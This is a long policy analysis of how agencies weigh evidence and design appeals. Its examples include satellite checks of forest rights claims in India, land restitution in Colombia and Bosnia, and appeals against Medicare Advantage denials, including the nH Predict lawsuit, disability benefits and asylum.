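Small plots are hard to see. If each pixel covers 24 by 24 metres, a 0.1-hectare plot fills fewer than two pixels. With 5-metre pixels it fills about 40, but nearly half of the pixels that touch it also cover neighbouring land. If the village map is misaligned with the image by 10 metres, almost a third of a square plot this size falls on a neighbour's land.

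Rule 12A counts tree crops and fields resting between crops as part of a farm, but from above they can look like forest. Critics from a national network of forest dwellers, quoted in Geospatial World's *Experts find satellite-based study of forest rights faulty*, said a satellite study for Maharashtra's forest department classed recognised land as faulty unless it looked purely cultivated. Even so, 85% of the 35,044 plots the study analysed were under cultivation in 2005–06. The critics said that, judging by the study's own data, only 2% of claims could be false.

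An image can also make an invalid claim look valid. It may show an obvious field without showing who farmed it.

### How a supplement becomes the deciding proof

Gujarat's villages sent about 182,000 individual claims to the higher committees, which refused 113,000 that the assemblies had approved. The claimants' own breakdown of these refusals in court was more complicated than later accounts, which often blame satellite images for all of them.

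| Reason given for refusal | Claims |
|---|---|
| Fewer than two pieces of evidence, and no support in the satellite map | 45,000 |
| Fewer than two pieces of evidence, with no satellite check | 29,000 |
| No certificate of tribal status | 9,000 |
| No proof of three generations' residence | 8,500 |
| Claimant not in possession of the land | 7,000 |

These figures leave about 14,500 refusals unexplained. They suggest that the committees' narrow idea of evidence caused much of the harm, because in 29,000 cases nobody looked at an image. The claimants said the committees had ignored the villages' reports of houses, levelled ground and embankments. The state replied that a report written after 2007 couldn't prove who held the land in 2005. This is a fair point about the date, but an inspector can often estimate the age of a house or an embankment.

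The court held that demanding strict proof from people who were often illiterate, or deciding a claim on satellite images alone, would defeat the purpose of the act. It ordered the state to decide 128,866 pending claims under the proper rules, and to consider site reports, photographs, old receipts, court records and images from sources other than BISAG. Under the judgment, an image of dense forest in 2005 can count against a claimant, provided the committee also weighs all the other evidence. Some activists wrongly say the judgment allows images to support a claim but never to defeat one.

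Eleven years later, 30 people in the Gujarat village of Khedasan had their claims refused. The notices cited a verification report by the GEER Foundation, an ecological research body set up by the state forest department. The foundation hadn't found them in possession of the land on its satellite images. Vats (2024), in *Why Gujarat’s use of tech to verify forest rights claims is concerning*, reports that the villagers had their assembly's verification and their own GPS maps. A district official said they had provided no other evidence and that the committee didn't base its conclusions on the foundation's report. The wording of the notices makes the second statement hard to believe. In March a forest officer gave the villagers ten days to leave. They went to the High Court, and Land Conflict Watch (2024) lists their case as pending.

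In neighbouring Aravalli district, the committee refused 207 of 478 claims after a similar check. A local activist said each notice gave the same three possible reasons without specifying which applied: the image showed no possession, the forest officer hadn't recommended approval, or the claimant had a government job or pension. A farmer who doesn't know which reason she has to answer can't sensibly choose what evidence to bring.

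Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are valid, and analysts see cultivation in the image on 60% of the valid plots and 10% of the invalid ones. That leaves 450 claims unconfirmed, of which 360, or 80%, are valid. If the committee approves the confirmed claims and refuses the rest, it makes 360 wrongful denials and 10 wrongful approvals. Suppose it instead sends inspectors to see the unconfirmed plots and hear the elders, and the inspectors accept 90% of the valid claims and 30% of the invalid ones. Wrongful denials then fall to 36, and wrongful approvals rise to 37.

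The images work better when claimants can respond to them. In Gujarat's Narmada district, people in more than 150 villages learned to record the corners of their plots by GPS and lay them over images from 2005 and 2009. The environmental magazine Down To Earth describes a meeting in Mathavali in November 2016 where the assembly projected the results onto a sheet. A few claimants admitted that they had cleared forest after 2005, and the assembly removed that land from their claims. One man explained that the trees around his field had grown, which his neighbours could check.

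The GEER Foundation then re-examined 4,000 claims from 50 of these villages and found close to 97% genuine, according to the non-profit that had trained the villagers. We would expect a high figure, because the villages had already removed some bad claims. But the same foundation confirmed none of the 30 Khedasan claims, and for these 4,000 it had exact plot coordinates from the assemblies.

### Madhya Pradesh's claims app

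In February 2019 the Supreme Court directed states to evict people whose individual claims they had refused, according to Down To Earth's *IFR review*. It suspended the order after protests. SabrangIndia's *MP gov’t acknowledges historical injustice on tribal communities in rejecting land claims* reports that many states admitted procedural lapses in their refusals. The court told them to review the cases. Madhya Pradesh had refused 354,787 of 579,411 individual claims, or 61%. In October 2019 it launched VanMitra, an app and website for the review.

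VanMitra is a filing system and doesn't judge the evidence. It was meant to make the process more transparent and reduce human error. For *How MP Govt’s VanMitra Portal Threatens Tribal Rights Over Forest Land*, IndiaSpend contacted 25 claimants and found that none had filed the claim personally. Some had paid a kiosk operator 100 rupees to do it. People in one village said their assembly had supported their claims, but the website showed that the assembly had refused them. A researcher explained that whoever held the committee's login, usually a local official, could enter its decision.

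Activists said the website was also often unavailable. The state's director of tribal affairs said that only part of it was down, temporarily, and that this wasn't common. Independent researchers calculated that reviewers had refused about 74% of claims by June 2021. Campaigners quoted by Nitnaware, in *20 years since Forest Rights Act*, put the share refused again at nearly half. Either rate could be high partly because the state had already refused these claims once. A 2025 letter to the state from the national tribal affairs ministry is stronger evidence that the app itself was at fault. In it, the ministry said the app was undermining the assemblies' rights, as Choubey (2025) reports in *Centre asks MP govt to look into forest rights claims*.

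The state could fix the login problem cheaply. The committee could read each entry aloud at the next assembly meeting and upload a photograph of the signed resolution, and the software could block any village-level refusal entered without that photograph.

### Titles to part of a farm

Some claimants get a title to only part of their land. Colonial foresters created *forest villages* to house labourers and gave them plots to farm. Hindustan Times' *Never-ending injustice* (2023), by two researchers at the environmental institute ATREE, examined ten such villages in Madhya Pradesh. Titles covered 11% to 61% of the land people lived on or farmed. Some households with 1.5 hectares had a title to a third of it or less. The state counted their claims as accepted, so its review of refusals left them out.

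Officials in Gujarat say people often guess the size of their plots, so an award smaller than the claim isn't always a wrongful denial. This explanation doesn't fit the forest villages well, because the forest department had marked out their boundaries. The department also held the records but still asked the villagers for proof.

ATREE helped two of the villages map every plot, compare the maps with 2005 images and correct the maps in the assembly. The district committee accepted all the maps and issued a first round of titles, according to ATREE's *Securing IFR for the forest villages of Madhya Pradesh using geospatial technology*. The test covered only two villages, both with expert help, but it shows that villages can use images to recover land that earlier officials left out.

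### What the national figures show

The national Ministry of Tribal Affairs adds up the states' monthly reports. The December figures below come from its *Claims under FRA, 2006* (2026), and the June figures come from Kashmir Life's *Only 6,020 Titles Distributed Against 46,090 FRA Claims in Jammu Kashmir*.

| | To 31 December 2025 | To 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 5,192,219 | 5,401,561 |
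| Titles issued | 2,543,580 | 2,542,359 |
| Claims refused | 1,890,360 | 1,813,232 |
| Claims pending | 758,279 | 1,045,970 |

By June 2026 the states had refused about 42% of the claims they had decided. The figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, and even the counts aren't very reliable, because the running totals of titles and refusals both fell, which shouldn't happen. In December, nearly two years after the Khedasan notices, Gujarat reported that it had refused no individual claims and had 84,387 claims pending.

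Chitta Ranjan Pani, a natural resources researcher, wrote in Down To Earth that the states had refused 47,901 community claims by March 2026. The figure had been 53,766 the previous December. Madhya Pradesh's total fell from 12,191 to 6,285, slightly more than the whole national drop, perhaps because the state reopened or recounted claims. A single refusal can affect a whole village, so more people lose out than there are refused claims. Pani also criticises the official atlases of land that villages might claim, because several states built them largely from census data, which don't record a village's share of reserved forest.

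### Newer AI mapping

People marked the plots in Gujarat's first round of satellite checks, often in remote offices and without visiting the land, according to the campaign briefing *Millions of Tribals and Forest Dwellers Risk Eviction Orders After April 2nd*. A machine-learning system would learn to recognise fields or buildings from labelled examples. It could compare many more images than a person and apply the same test everywhere, but it would also repeat any errors in that test.

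Satheesh (2025) reviewed existing methods in *Geospatial artificial intelligence for automating forest land encroachment detection in India* and judged automatic detection feasible. The obstacles include a lack of Indian training data, heavy cloud, seasonal change and encroachments smaller than 0.1 hectares. Models that work in the open forests of central India often do badly in denser ones. Satheesh also points out that a building or field inside a forest may be legal, so the system would need maps of recognised rights to distinguish legal use from encroachment. Those maps wouldn't include families whose claims are still pending.

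Madhya Pradesh began testing a system of this kind in five forest divisions in 2025. Its model compares images from three dates, flags changes such as new crops or construction, and alerts staff, who visit the site and upload photographs (ThePrint, *MP becomes first state to implement AI-based real-time forest management system*). The system doesn't decide forest rights claims, but it could affect them if staff treat an alert about a claimant's field as proof of encroachment. The department should therefore check every alert against pending claims before anyone acts on it. Even if the model detects recent clearing well, it provides little evidence of who was farming in 2005, when the images were different and often coarser.

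### The case for using images

Conservationists want satellite checks because some people clear forest and then claim it. Praveen Bhargav of Wildlife First, one of the groups challenging the act in the Supreme Court, told Down To Earth that, according to official reports, satellite images showed some claimed land was still intact forest in 2005. He also cited a government audit that found six times as much encroachment in Karnataka as the state had recorded. The admissions in Mathavali confirm that some villagers claim land they cleared too late, and two dated images revealed this more easily than a list of elders would have.

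The amount of land involved may be large. In 2016 the government told parliament that 1.48 million hectares of forest were under encroachment. But that figure may include land that people had farmed since before 2005 and were entitled to claim, so we can't use it to measure false claims.

The available estimates suggest that false claims are a minority. A study by The Energy and Resources Institute found that less than 5% of the land recognised in Maharashtra by 2012 broke the act's rules, and it counted some land with trees on it as a breach. In Odisha, the only state that had reported its reasons by 2017, officials attributed 9% of refusals to encroachment after the cut-off date and about 35% to insufficient evidence. Some of the claims refused for insufficient evidence may also have been false, since a person who arrived in 2010 would have little evidence from 2005.

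A case from the Megamalai forest in Tamil Nadu shows why officials can't rely on villagers' word alone. A court-appointed committee identified 118 government employees as encroachers in the wider forest area, and judges asked whether outsiders were responsible for the silk-cotton plantations there. The state's lawyer replied that the authorities had tacitly allowed the crop before the land became reserved forest, according to the Supreme Court of India's *A John Kennedy vs State Of Tamil Nadu* (2026). On 6 November the court ruled that growing commercial crops isn't a forest right and appointed a committee under a former chief justice to examine the claims, as LiveLaw's *Commercial Crop Cultivation Cannot Be Recognized As Forest Right To Justify Presence* (2026) reports. A payroll search could expose the government employees, but an image couldn't, because their fields look like anyone else's.

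The evidence that titles cause forest loss is weaker. The environment ministry's 2023 forest report listed titles among the causes of negative change, and the tribal affairs ministry asked for scientific proof (Nandi and Tulsian (2025), in *Ministry vs ministry on forest tribes claim*). Granting title to an existing field doesn't by itself remove any forest. People may still clear land if they expect a late claim to succeed, and a firm cut-off date backed by images is a reasonable way to discourage them.

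### When two families claim the same field

Earlier sections recommended a low threshold for approval where a wrongful denial does much more harm than a wrongful approval. This still makes sense when a family claims state land that nobody else uses, because a wrongful approval would take some forest from the state without taking anyone's home. It doesn't work when two families claim the same field, because wrongly approving one family's claim means wrongly denying the other's.

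Suppose exactly one of two families, A and B, is entitled to a plot, and the probability that it is A is *p*. Let L_A be the harm to A of wrongly losing the land and L_B the harm to B. The agency should choose A when

*p* ≥ L_B / (L_A + L_B).

If two rival claimants would suffer equally from wrongly losing the land, the threshold for approving a claim is a 0.50 probability that it is right, however severe the loss. Suppose the agency instead uses a threshold of 0.10 for whoever applies first. If it approves 100 claims that each have a 10% chance of being right, it will on average dispossess 90 rightful holders to protect 10.

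If the state can compensate B with a comparable farm nearby, so that her loss is only a ninth as bad as A's would be, the threshold falls to 0.10. If A would accept another farm instead, the threshold rises. Any compensation has to be arranged before the decision, because B's family would need food while they waited for it.

The rival claimant may also be the whole village. An individual title on shared pasture takes grazing from everyone else, and a community that can't prove its old boundaries may find it hard to object. Public meetings help, since neighbours usually know who farmed where, but they can go wrong if a powerful family controls the assembly or neighbours agree to support one another's claims. Campaigners say Gujarat's assemblies approved 98% of claims, compared with 62% at the next level. The assemblies' high rate could mean that nearly all the claims were genuine, or that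 few people want to refuse a neighbour in public.

### Colombia's shifted burden of proof

Colombia has had to deal with rival holders on a large scale. During decades of armed conflict, millions of people fled their homes, and others took over many of their farms through forced sales or by moving in. Law 1448 of 2011 lets people claim back land they lost through the conflict since 1 January 1991. A government agency investigates each application and decides whether to enter it in a register. Registered claims then go to specialised judges.

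In court, the claimant needs only basic evidence that she owned, possessed or worked the land and was displaced. The burden of proof then passes to whoever opposes her. Judges must also presume by law that certain sales were invalid, for example if the buyer paid less than half the land's value or there was widespread violence in the area. A buyer can rebut these presumptions with evidence, but not the one that applies if a court has convicted him of belonging to or financing an illegal armed group.

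Under Colombian law, the burden of proof doesn't shift to an opponent who was also displaced from the same land, because relaxed proof for one victim would then work against another. An opponent who loses can receive compensation up to the value of the land, but only if she proves "good faith free of fault", meaning that she took care to check how the seller had obtained it. This test is sensible for a company with lawyers, but it was very harsh on poor farmers who had settled on abandoned land without knowing its history. In 2016 the Constitutional Court told judges to apply it flexibly to vulnerable occupants who had played no part in the dispossession.

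Claimants have won most of the cases that reached judgment. But in the law's first ten years the agency declined to register well over half of the applications it processed, so most applicants never reached the stage where the burden of proof shifts. Some of those refusals were surely right, since the law doesn't cover every loss of land. A designer who relaxes the proof required in court should check that officials at an earlier stage aren't applying a stricter test.

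### Computer matching in mass claims programmes

The United Nations Compensation Commission, which dealt with losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, received about 2.7 million claims. More than 900,000 came from people who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait, many of them migrant workers who had fled without their papers. They could claim a small fixed sum with simple proof of when they left. Staff used computers to compare their names with border, airline and evacuation records, and used samples to judge claims that didn't match. The commission paid most of these claimants from Iraqi oil revenue.

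Low standards of evidence were fairly safe here because the awards were small and no other claimant held the money. The commission could accept some wrongful approvals without evicting anyone, although Iraq's people paid for them.

Bosnia's property commission, created by the 1995 peace agreement, decided who had lawfully held each home or piece of land on 1 April 1992, just before the war. It compared claims with copies of property records, so refugees didn't have to find lost deeds, and it disregarded transfers made under duress. By the end of 2003 it had issued more than 300,000 decisions.

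Many of the homes had new occupants, some of whom were also refugees. The commission didn't weigh their needs against the former holder's right. Local authorities had to evict the occupants and provide temporary housing for those with nowhere else to go. Many authorities obstructed returns at first. After international officials imposed new laws and dismissed some of the people responsible, local authorities carried out more than 90% of repossession claims.

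| Programme | How it relaxed proof | What it did for rival holders |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia's land restitution | Basic evidence shifts the burden | No shift against another displaced person; compensation for careful buyers |
| UN Compensation Commission | Computer matching and samples | Few rivals, since it paid money |
| Bosnia's property commission | Staff searched official records | Temporary housing for occupants in need |

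An Indian district committee could use computers in a similar way without letting them refuse any claim. Software could compare the boundaries of every claim in a village and flag those that overlap. If no other claim overlaps a plot, the committee could accept site evidence and elders' statements on a low standard of proof. If the forest department disagrees, the committee could ask it for dated evidence. Where two families' claims overlap, the committee should hear both families at the site and apply the same standard to each.

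## Designing appeals that reach wrongly refused people

Land committees, benefits agencies and asylum offices will all refuse some valid claims, however carefully they weigh the evidence. The usual remedy is an appeal, which helps only the people who bring one.

Process A in the running example wrongly refuses 350 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 28 wrongful denials and 322 stand. A tribunal that never made a mistake would correct 35. If 20% appealed and the success rate stayed at 80%, the agency would correct 56.

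Suppose the agency instead reviews all 3,050 refusals without waiting for anyone to ask. Because the reviewers never meet the claimants, they catch only 60% of the wrongful denials, but they still correct 210.

| | Cases examined | Wrongful denials corrected | Wrongful denials that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 305 | 28 | 322 |
| Automatic review of every refusal | 3,050 | 210 | 140 |
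| Automatic review, then appeals | About 3,320 | 221 | 129 |

The table assumes that 10% of rightly refused people also appeal, and that reviewers mistakenly reverse 5% of correct refusals. At $500 a hearing and $60 a review, appeals cost about $5,400 for each wrongful denial corrected, and automatic review costs about $870. But the reviewers' mistakes also add 135 wrongful approvals. If each of those costs $10,000, automatic review costs about $7,300 per correction and is no longer cheaper. It still reaches far more people, and would correct more wrongful denials than appeals do even if it caught only one in ten of them.

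Reviewing an appeal is much like the second review before a refusal, discussed earlier, except that some people have already lost money or treatment by the time the reviewer opens the file.

### How often people appeal and win

Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, shows the same pattern as the example. Its insurers denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or about 380,000. Nobody appealed the 3.6 million other denials.

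| Programme | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% of denials | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to a nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% of denials | 95% |
| British disability benefit, first decisions, 2021–2025 | 7% of decisions | 65% of those heard |
| US disability benefits, 2025 fiscal year | No comparable figure | 16% at the first stage, 50% at a hearing |
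| British asylum and protection, April–June 2026 | No comparable figure | 39% of those decided |

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a newer, lower reversal rate for Medicare Advantage, 67% in 2025. That figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, so it doesn't show that the rate has fallen.

The British benefit in the table is Personal Independence Payment (PIP). In *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), government statisticians followed 3.6 million first decisions and found that tribunals had overturned 3% of them at a hearing. Some of those decisions were awards that the claimant thought too low. The figures start at the medical assessment, so they leave out people the department refused earlier for not returning a form. People refused on these procedural grounds may include many of those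 least able to appeal.

Nick Ortiz Law, a firm that reproduces figures from the US Social Security Administration (SSA), reports that officials allowed 36% of initial disability claims in the 2025 fiscal year. The rates for initial claims and for each stage of appeal describe different people, because judges in 2025 were often hearing claims from earlier years. Following the people who applied in a single year avoids this problem but takes time. SSA's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026) cautions that its count of appeals by people who applied in 2025 may be too low, because many recently refused applicants can still appeal.

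The asylum figure comes from *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Appeals matter a great deal in the asylum system. According to the Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?*, for every year of claim from 2007 to 2022, the share of people eventually granted protection or other leave was 8 to 29 percentage points higher than the share granted it at first. Some of the later grants may reflect new dangers in the claimant's country rather than a mistake in the first decision.

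### The "90% error rate" in the nH Predict case

People often mistake a high reversal rate among appeals for the error rate among all refusals. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, over nH Predict. This software compares a patient with a database of six million others to estimate how much care she will need after leaving hospital. The estates alleged in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that UnitedHealth used it to override doctors and knew it had a 90% error rate.

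The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) bases this figure on their belief that insurers or judges reverse more than 90% of the denials that patients challenge. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, citing a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

If both figures are right, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. We know almost nothing about whether the other 99,800 denials were correct. The overall share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if none were.

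People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate can be much higher than the error rate. In the running example, suppose 35 of the 350 wrongly refused people appeal, but only 5 of the 2,700 rightly refused people do. If the tribunal allows 28 of these 40 appeals, its reversal rate is 70%, although 11.5% of all refusals were wrong.

A reversal may not mean the first decision was a mistake. The doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal. An insurer may also reverse a denial for tactical reasons, as KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing that review lowers the plan's published quality rating.

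Appeals can also miss errors. Gene Lokken, whose estate is one of the plaintiffs, broke his leg and ankle at 91. When UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care, he appealed and lost. His denial is therefore treated as correct when reversal rates are calculated, although his estate disputes that it was. None of these figures directly measures the accuracy of the software, which predicts how much care a patient needs. Finding its error rate would require comparing its predictions with what patients needed, including patients whose care the insurer approved.

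UnitedHealth denies the allegations and objects in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the 90% figure seems to come from market-wide data. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), by August 2026 the court had dismissed all but two contract-based claims and had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, and nobody had given a deposition.

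Better evidence now comes from the US health department's inspector general, whose report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, handled half of these requests and denied 14% of those it handled. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that the figure for UnitedHealth's own plans was 99.7%.

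Across the 19 insurers, patients appealed 18% of these denials and won 95% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 17% of all the denials they had made. At least that share was wrong, unless many of the reversals were tactical or depended on new documents. The true share is probably higher, because if nearly every contested denial was wrong, it is unlikely that every uncontested one was right. But HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that the same insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation hospitals. Reversal rates are therefore useful for deciding where to look first, and random audits of uncontested refusals can then establish how many were wrong.

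### Making it possible to appeal

The refusal notice is the first obstacle to an appeal. UnitedHealth told Lokken that "more inpatient days at the skilled nursing facility are not medically necessary". His family could hardly rebut this, because it doesn't state a fact about him. If the notice had said he could already climb stairs unaided, they would have known to ask his physiotherapist for a letter. Since 1 January 2026 insurers have had to give specific reasons for denying prior authorisation, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*.

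If software influenced the decision, the person also needs to see its output. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that patients and doctors who asked for their nH Predict reports were told the information was proprietary, which the company denies. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors (Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the court allowed this because the plan's documents had promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The order took more than two years to obtain, which is too long for a patient facing discharge within days.

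A claimant needs to see the facts the software used about her and the results it produced from them so that she can point out errors, such as a match with someone else's employer. Agencies and vendors object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. That is a reasonable objection to publishing a whole fraud model, but a poor reason to withhold this information from her.

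Deadlines can exclude people who have the strongest cases. A Medicare Advantage patient may get only two days' notice that their nursing care will end, and must normally request a fast independent review by noon on the day before it does. A fast review is useful because a decision in three weeks would come too late, but a patient who is confused after an operation may not read the notice in time. An agency can set a short deadline for requests to keep a payment or service going and a much longer one for the appeal, and accept late appeals from people who were ill or never received the letter.

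Fees and formalities exclude people too. In Britain's immigration and asylum tribunal, 17% of the cases closed between April and June 2026 ended because the person hadn't paid the fee, and another 9% were invalid or late. These figures cover all immigration appeals, and some people will have had weak cases, but nobody examined the merits. An online-only route, such as the one for South Africa's social relief grant, also excludes people without a phone or data. Agencies should accept appeals by post, by telephone or in person, and treat any clear statement of disagreement as an appeal, whatever form it is on.

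Evidence is mixed on whether legal help benefits people who appeal. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak studied a Harvard legal clinic that offered representation at random to people with unemployment-benefit appeals. The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether claimants won, and it delayed decisions in their cases. Many people in the comparison group found a representative elsewhere, and everyone in the study had already sought help. Free help may therefore do more good earlier, when a person is deciding whether to appeal. An agency with little money could pay someone to phone each refused claimant, explain the reason for the refusal and offer to record an appeal during the call.

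### A fresh decision or a check of the first

An appeal can also fail because the second official repeats the first one's work. Before a PIP claimant can go to a tribunal, she must ask the department to reconsider its decision, a step called *mandatory reconsideration*. The department changed the award in 16% of the reconsiderations it completed for first decisions. Only 34% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal, so at least half ended with no change and no appeal.

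Some of those people had no case. But when others appealed, the department conceded 19% of appeals before the hearing, and tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions they heard. New evidence may explain part of this. The design of the reconsideration may too, because the official relies on the original assessment, according to the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review*. In Scotland, by contrast, an official who *redetermines* a disability claim decides it afresh.

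Fresh decisions are especially important when software prepared the file. If the software's summary left out a medical report, a reviewer who asks only whether the first decision was reasonable given that summary may conclude that it was. Like the second reviewers discussed earlier, appeal reviewers should start from the original documents.

American disability claimants face a similar extra stage, called reconsideration. It adds an average of eight months and succeeds 16% of the time, compared with 50% at a hearing before a judge, according to the Empire Justice Center, a New York legal-aid organisation. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would make the stage optional. This would speed up appeals for some people but lengthen the queue for hearings. If 100 people now ask for reconsideration and 16 win, at most 84 go on to a judge. If all 100 went straight to a judge, there would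 be at least 19% more cases to hear. Unless Congress funded the extra hearings, people would spend the eight months they had saved waiting for a judge.

Claimants must also be able to submit new evidence, because the refusal may be the first time anyone has told them what was missing. The appeal body has to decide which date the evidence should concern. A British benefits tribunal can consider a new medical letter, but only as evidence of the claimant's condition when the department made its decision. If her condition has since worsened, she must make a new claim. An asylum tribunal considers the danger at the time of the hearing, which makes more sense when the question is whether someone would be safe if sent back now.

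The burden of proof on appeal should usually stay where it was for the first decision. If it lies on the agency, a risk score cannot meet it without the records behind the score. In *Kerr* (2004), a case about a funeral payment, the House of Lords described a benefit claim as a joint investigation in which the department knows what questions to ask. The department lost because it had not asked for information that could have settled the case. A tribunal could apply the same approach to an agency that relied on a data match without checking it.

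### Payment during an appeal

A successful appeal may still come too late. British social security appeals that ended between April and June 2026 had taken an average of 37 weeks. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New Yorkers challenged rules that let the city stop their welfare payments before holding a full hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled that the hearing must come first, because stopping the money could deprive an eligible person "of the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court also required that recipients get notice of the reasons, be able to speak and question witnesses, and have an impartial person decide on the evidence presented at the hearing.

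Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court held that this case didn't govern disability payments, reasoning that they, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need. Congress later gave disability recipients much of the protection Eldridge had sought. If officials decide that a recipient has recovered, she can usually keep her payments until a judge rules, as long as she asks within about ten days of receiving the notice.

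Suppose 100 people appeal against losing $500 a month, their appeals take eight months and 60 of them win. Paying all of them until their appeals are decided costs $4,000 each. The agency owed that money to the 60 who win, so the extra cost is at most $160,000 for the other 40, or about $2,700 for each entitled person it protects. That is well worth paying if eight months without the money could mean losing a home. If continued payment attracts 60 more people with hopeless appeals, the cost rises to about $6,700 per entitled person, which may still be worth paying. If only 10 of the original 100 win, the cost is $36,000 per entitled person, and the case for continued payment is much weaker.

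Agencies can reduce this cost by recovering the money from people who lose their appeals. US food-aid households that keep their benefits during an appeal generally owe them back if they lose. But an honest claimant can't be sure she will win, and she may give up the payments or the appeal for fear of a $4,000 debt. Scotland pays *short-term assistance* to people who challenge a cut to their disability benefit, and doesn't ask for it back if they lose. As a compromise, agencies could recover the money only from people who lied or appealed without any arguable ground.

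Justice Hugo Black, who dissented in *Goldberg*, warned that if governments found it hard to stop payments, they would investigate applicants for longer before starting them. This objection is serious because new applicants would wait longer, and they have no payments to continue during an appeal. They need a fast decision, or a provisional payment of the kind described earlier. An agency that guarantees payment during appeals should publish how long new applicants wait, so that legislators can see whether Black was right.

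### Suspending a removal

The case for suspensive effect is clearest in asylum, because no later payment can undo a deportation to torture. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), which concerned an Eritrean journalist held by French police at a Paris airport, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that someone with substantial grounds for fearing torture must have access to an appeal that automatically suspends removal. Letting a judge suspend removal on request was not enough, because officials might deport the person before the judge ruled.

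Under EU asylum rules that began to apply in June 2026, claimants can normally stay in the country while they appeal. For several categories, including many claims that officials reject in fast-track procedures, this right isn't automatic. The claimant then has at least five days to ask a court for permission to stay, and can generally remain until the court answers. This may protect a person with a lawyer, but someone in a border centre who can't read the notice may miss the deadline even if her claim is valid.

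The main argument against letting people stay while they appeal is that it rewards weak appeals with more time in the country. In Britain, asylum appeals that ended between April and June 2026 had taken 72 weeks on average. If 39 of every 100 appeals succeed, the other 61 people also stay for well over a year, often at public expense. But if appeals did not suspend removal, the state could remove all 100 people, including the 39 whom judges would have allowed to stay. Shortening the wait to 12 weeks would save most of the cost of weak appeals without returning anyone before a decision.

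Some governments have tried removing people first and letting them appeal from abroad. In *Kiarie and Byndloss* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of two men facing deportation after drug offences, who argued that deportation would breach their right to family life. The Court found that they would struggle to instruct lawyers or give evidence from abroad, so their appeals wouldn't be effective. Both would be much harder for a refugee hiding from her own government.

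### Rights to an explanation and a human review

European and British law give people some rights against automated decisions, but the rights differ in when they apply.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | Important decisions made solely by automated means | Information about the logic, and safeguards that usually include human review |
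| UK data-protection law, as changed in February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Harmful decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems, even if a person decides | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

The EU's highest court has interpreted the first of these fairly broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In 2025 it considered the case of an Austrian woman refused a mobile-phone contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had produced the result, and that a complicated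 formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator had to weigh that claim against her right to an explanation.

If a public body makes automated decisions under a national statute, the details of human review depend largely on that statute. A more serious gap is that the British right to human intervention doesn't apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, and most of the systems described earlier leave the final refusal to a person. A claimant who suspects that an official merely clicked "refuse" would have to prove it, probably without the agency's records of how long the official spent on the file.

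Article 86 was meant to fill part of this gap. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding eligibility for public benefits and helping officials examine asylum claims. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these uses until 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so claimants probably can't rely on it before then. Even after that date, the act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. A government might argue that this exemption covers a tool that summarises asylum interviews, even though the outcome of a claim can depend on the summary.

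### Cost, backlog and weak appeals

Tribunals are already overloaded. Britain's social security tribunal received 46,000 appeals between April and June 2026 and closed 31,000. It had 129,000 waiting, about a year's work at that rate. IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* reports that average waits for social security appeals rose from 18 weeks in early 2013 to 35 in early 2026, and attributes much of the growth in appeals to a rise in underlying applications. If a telephone campaign persuaded twice as many people to appeal, everyone would wait longer, including those who would have appealed anyway.

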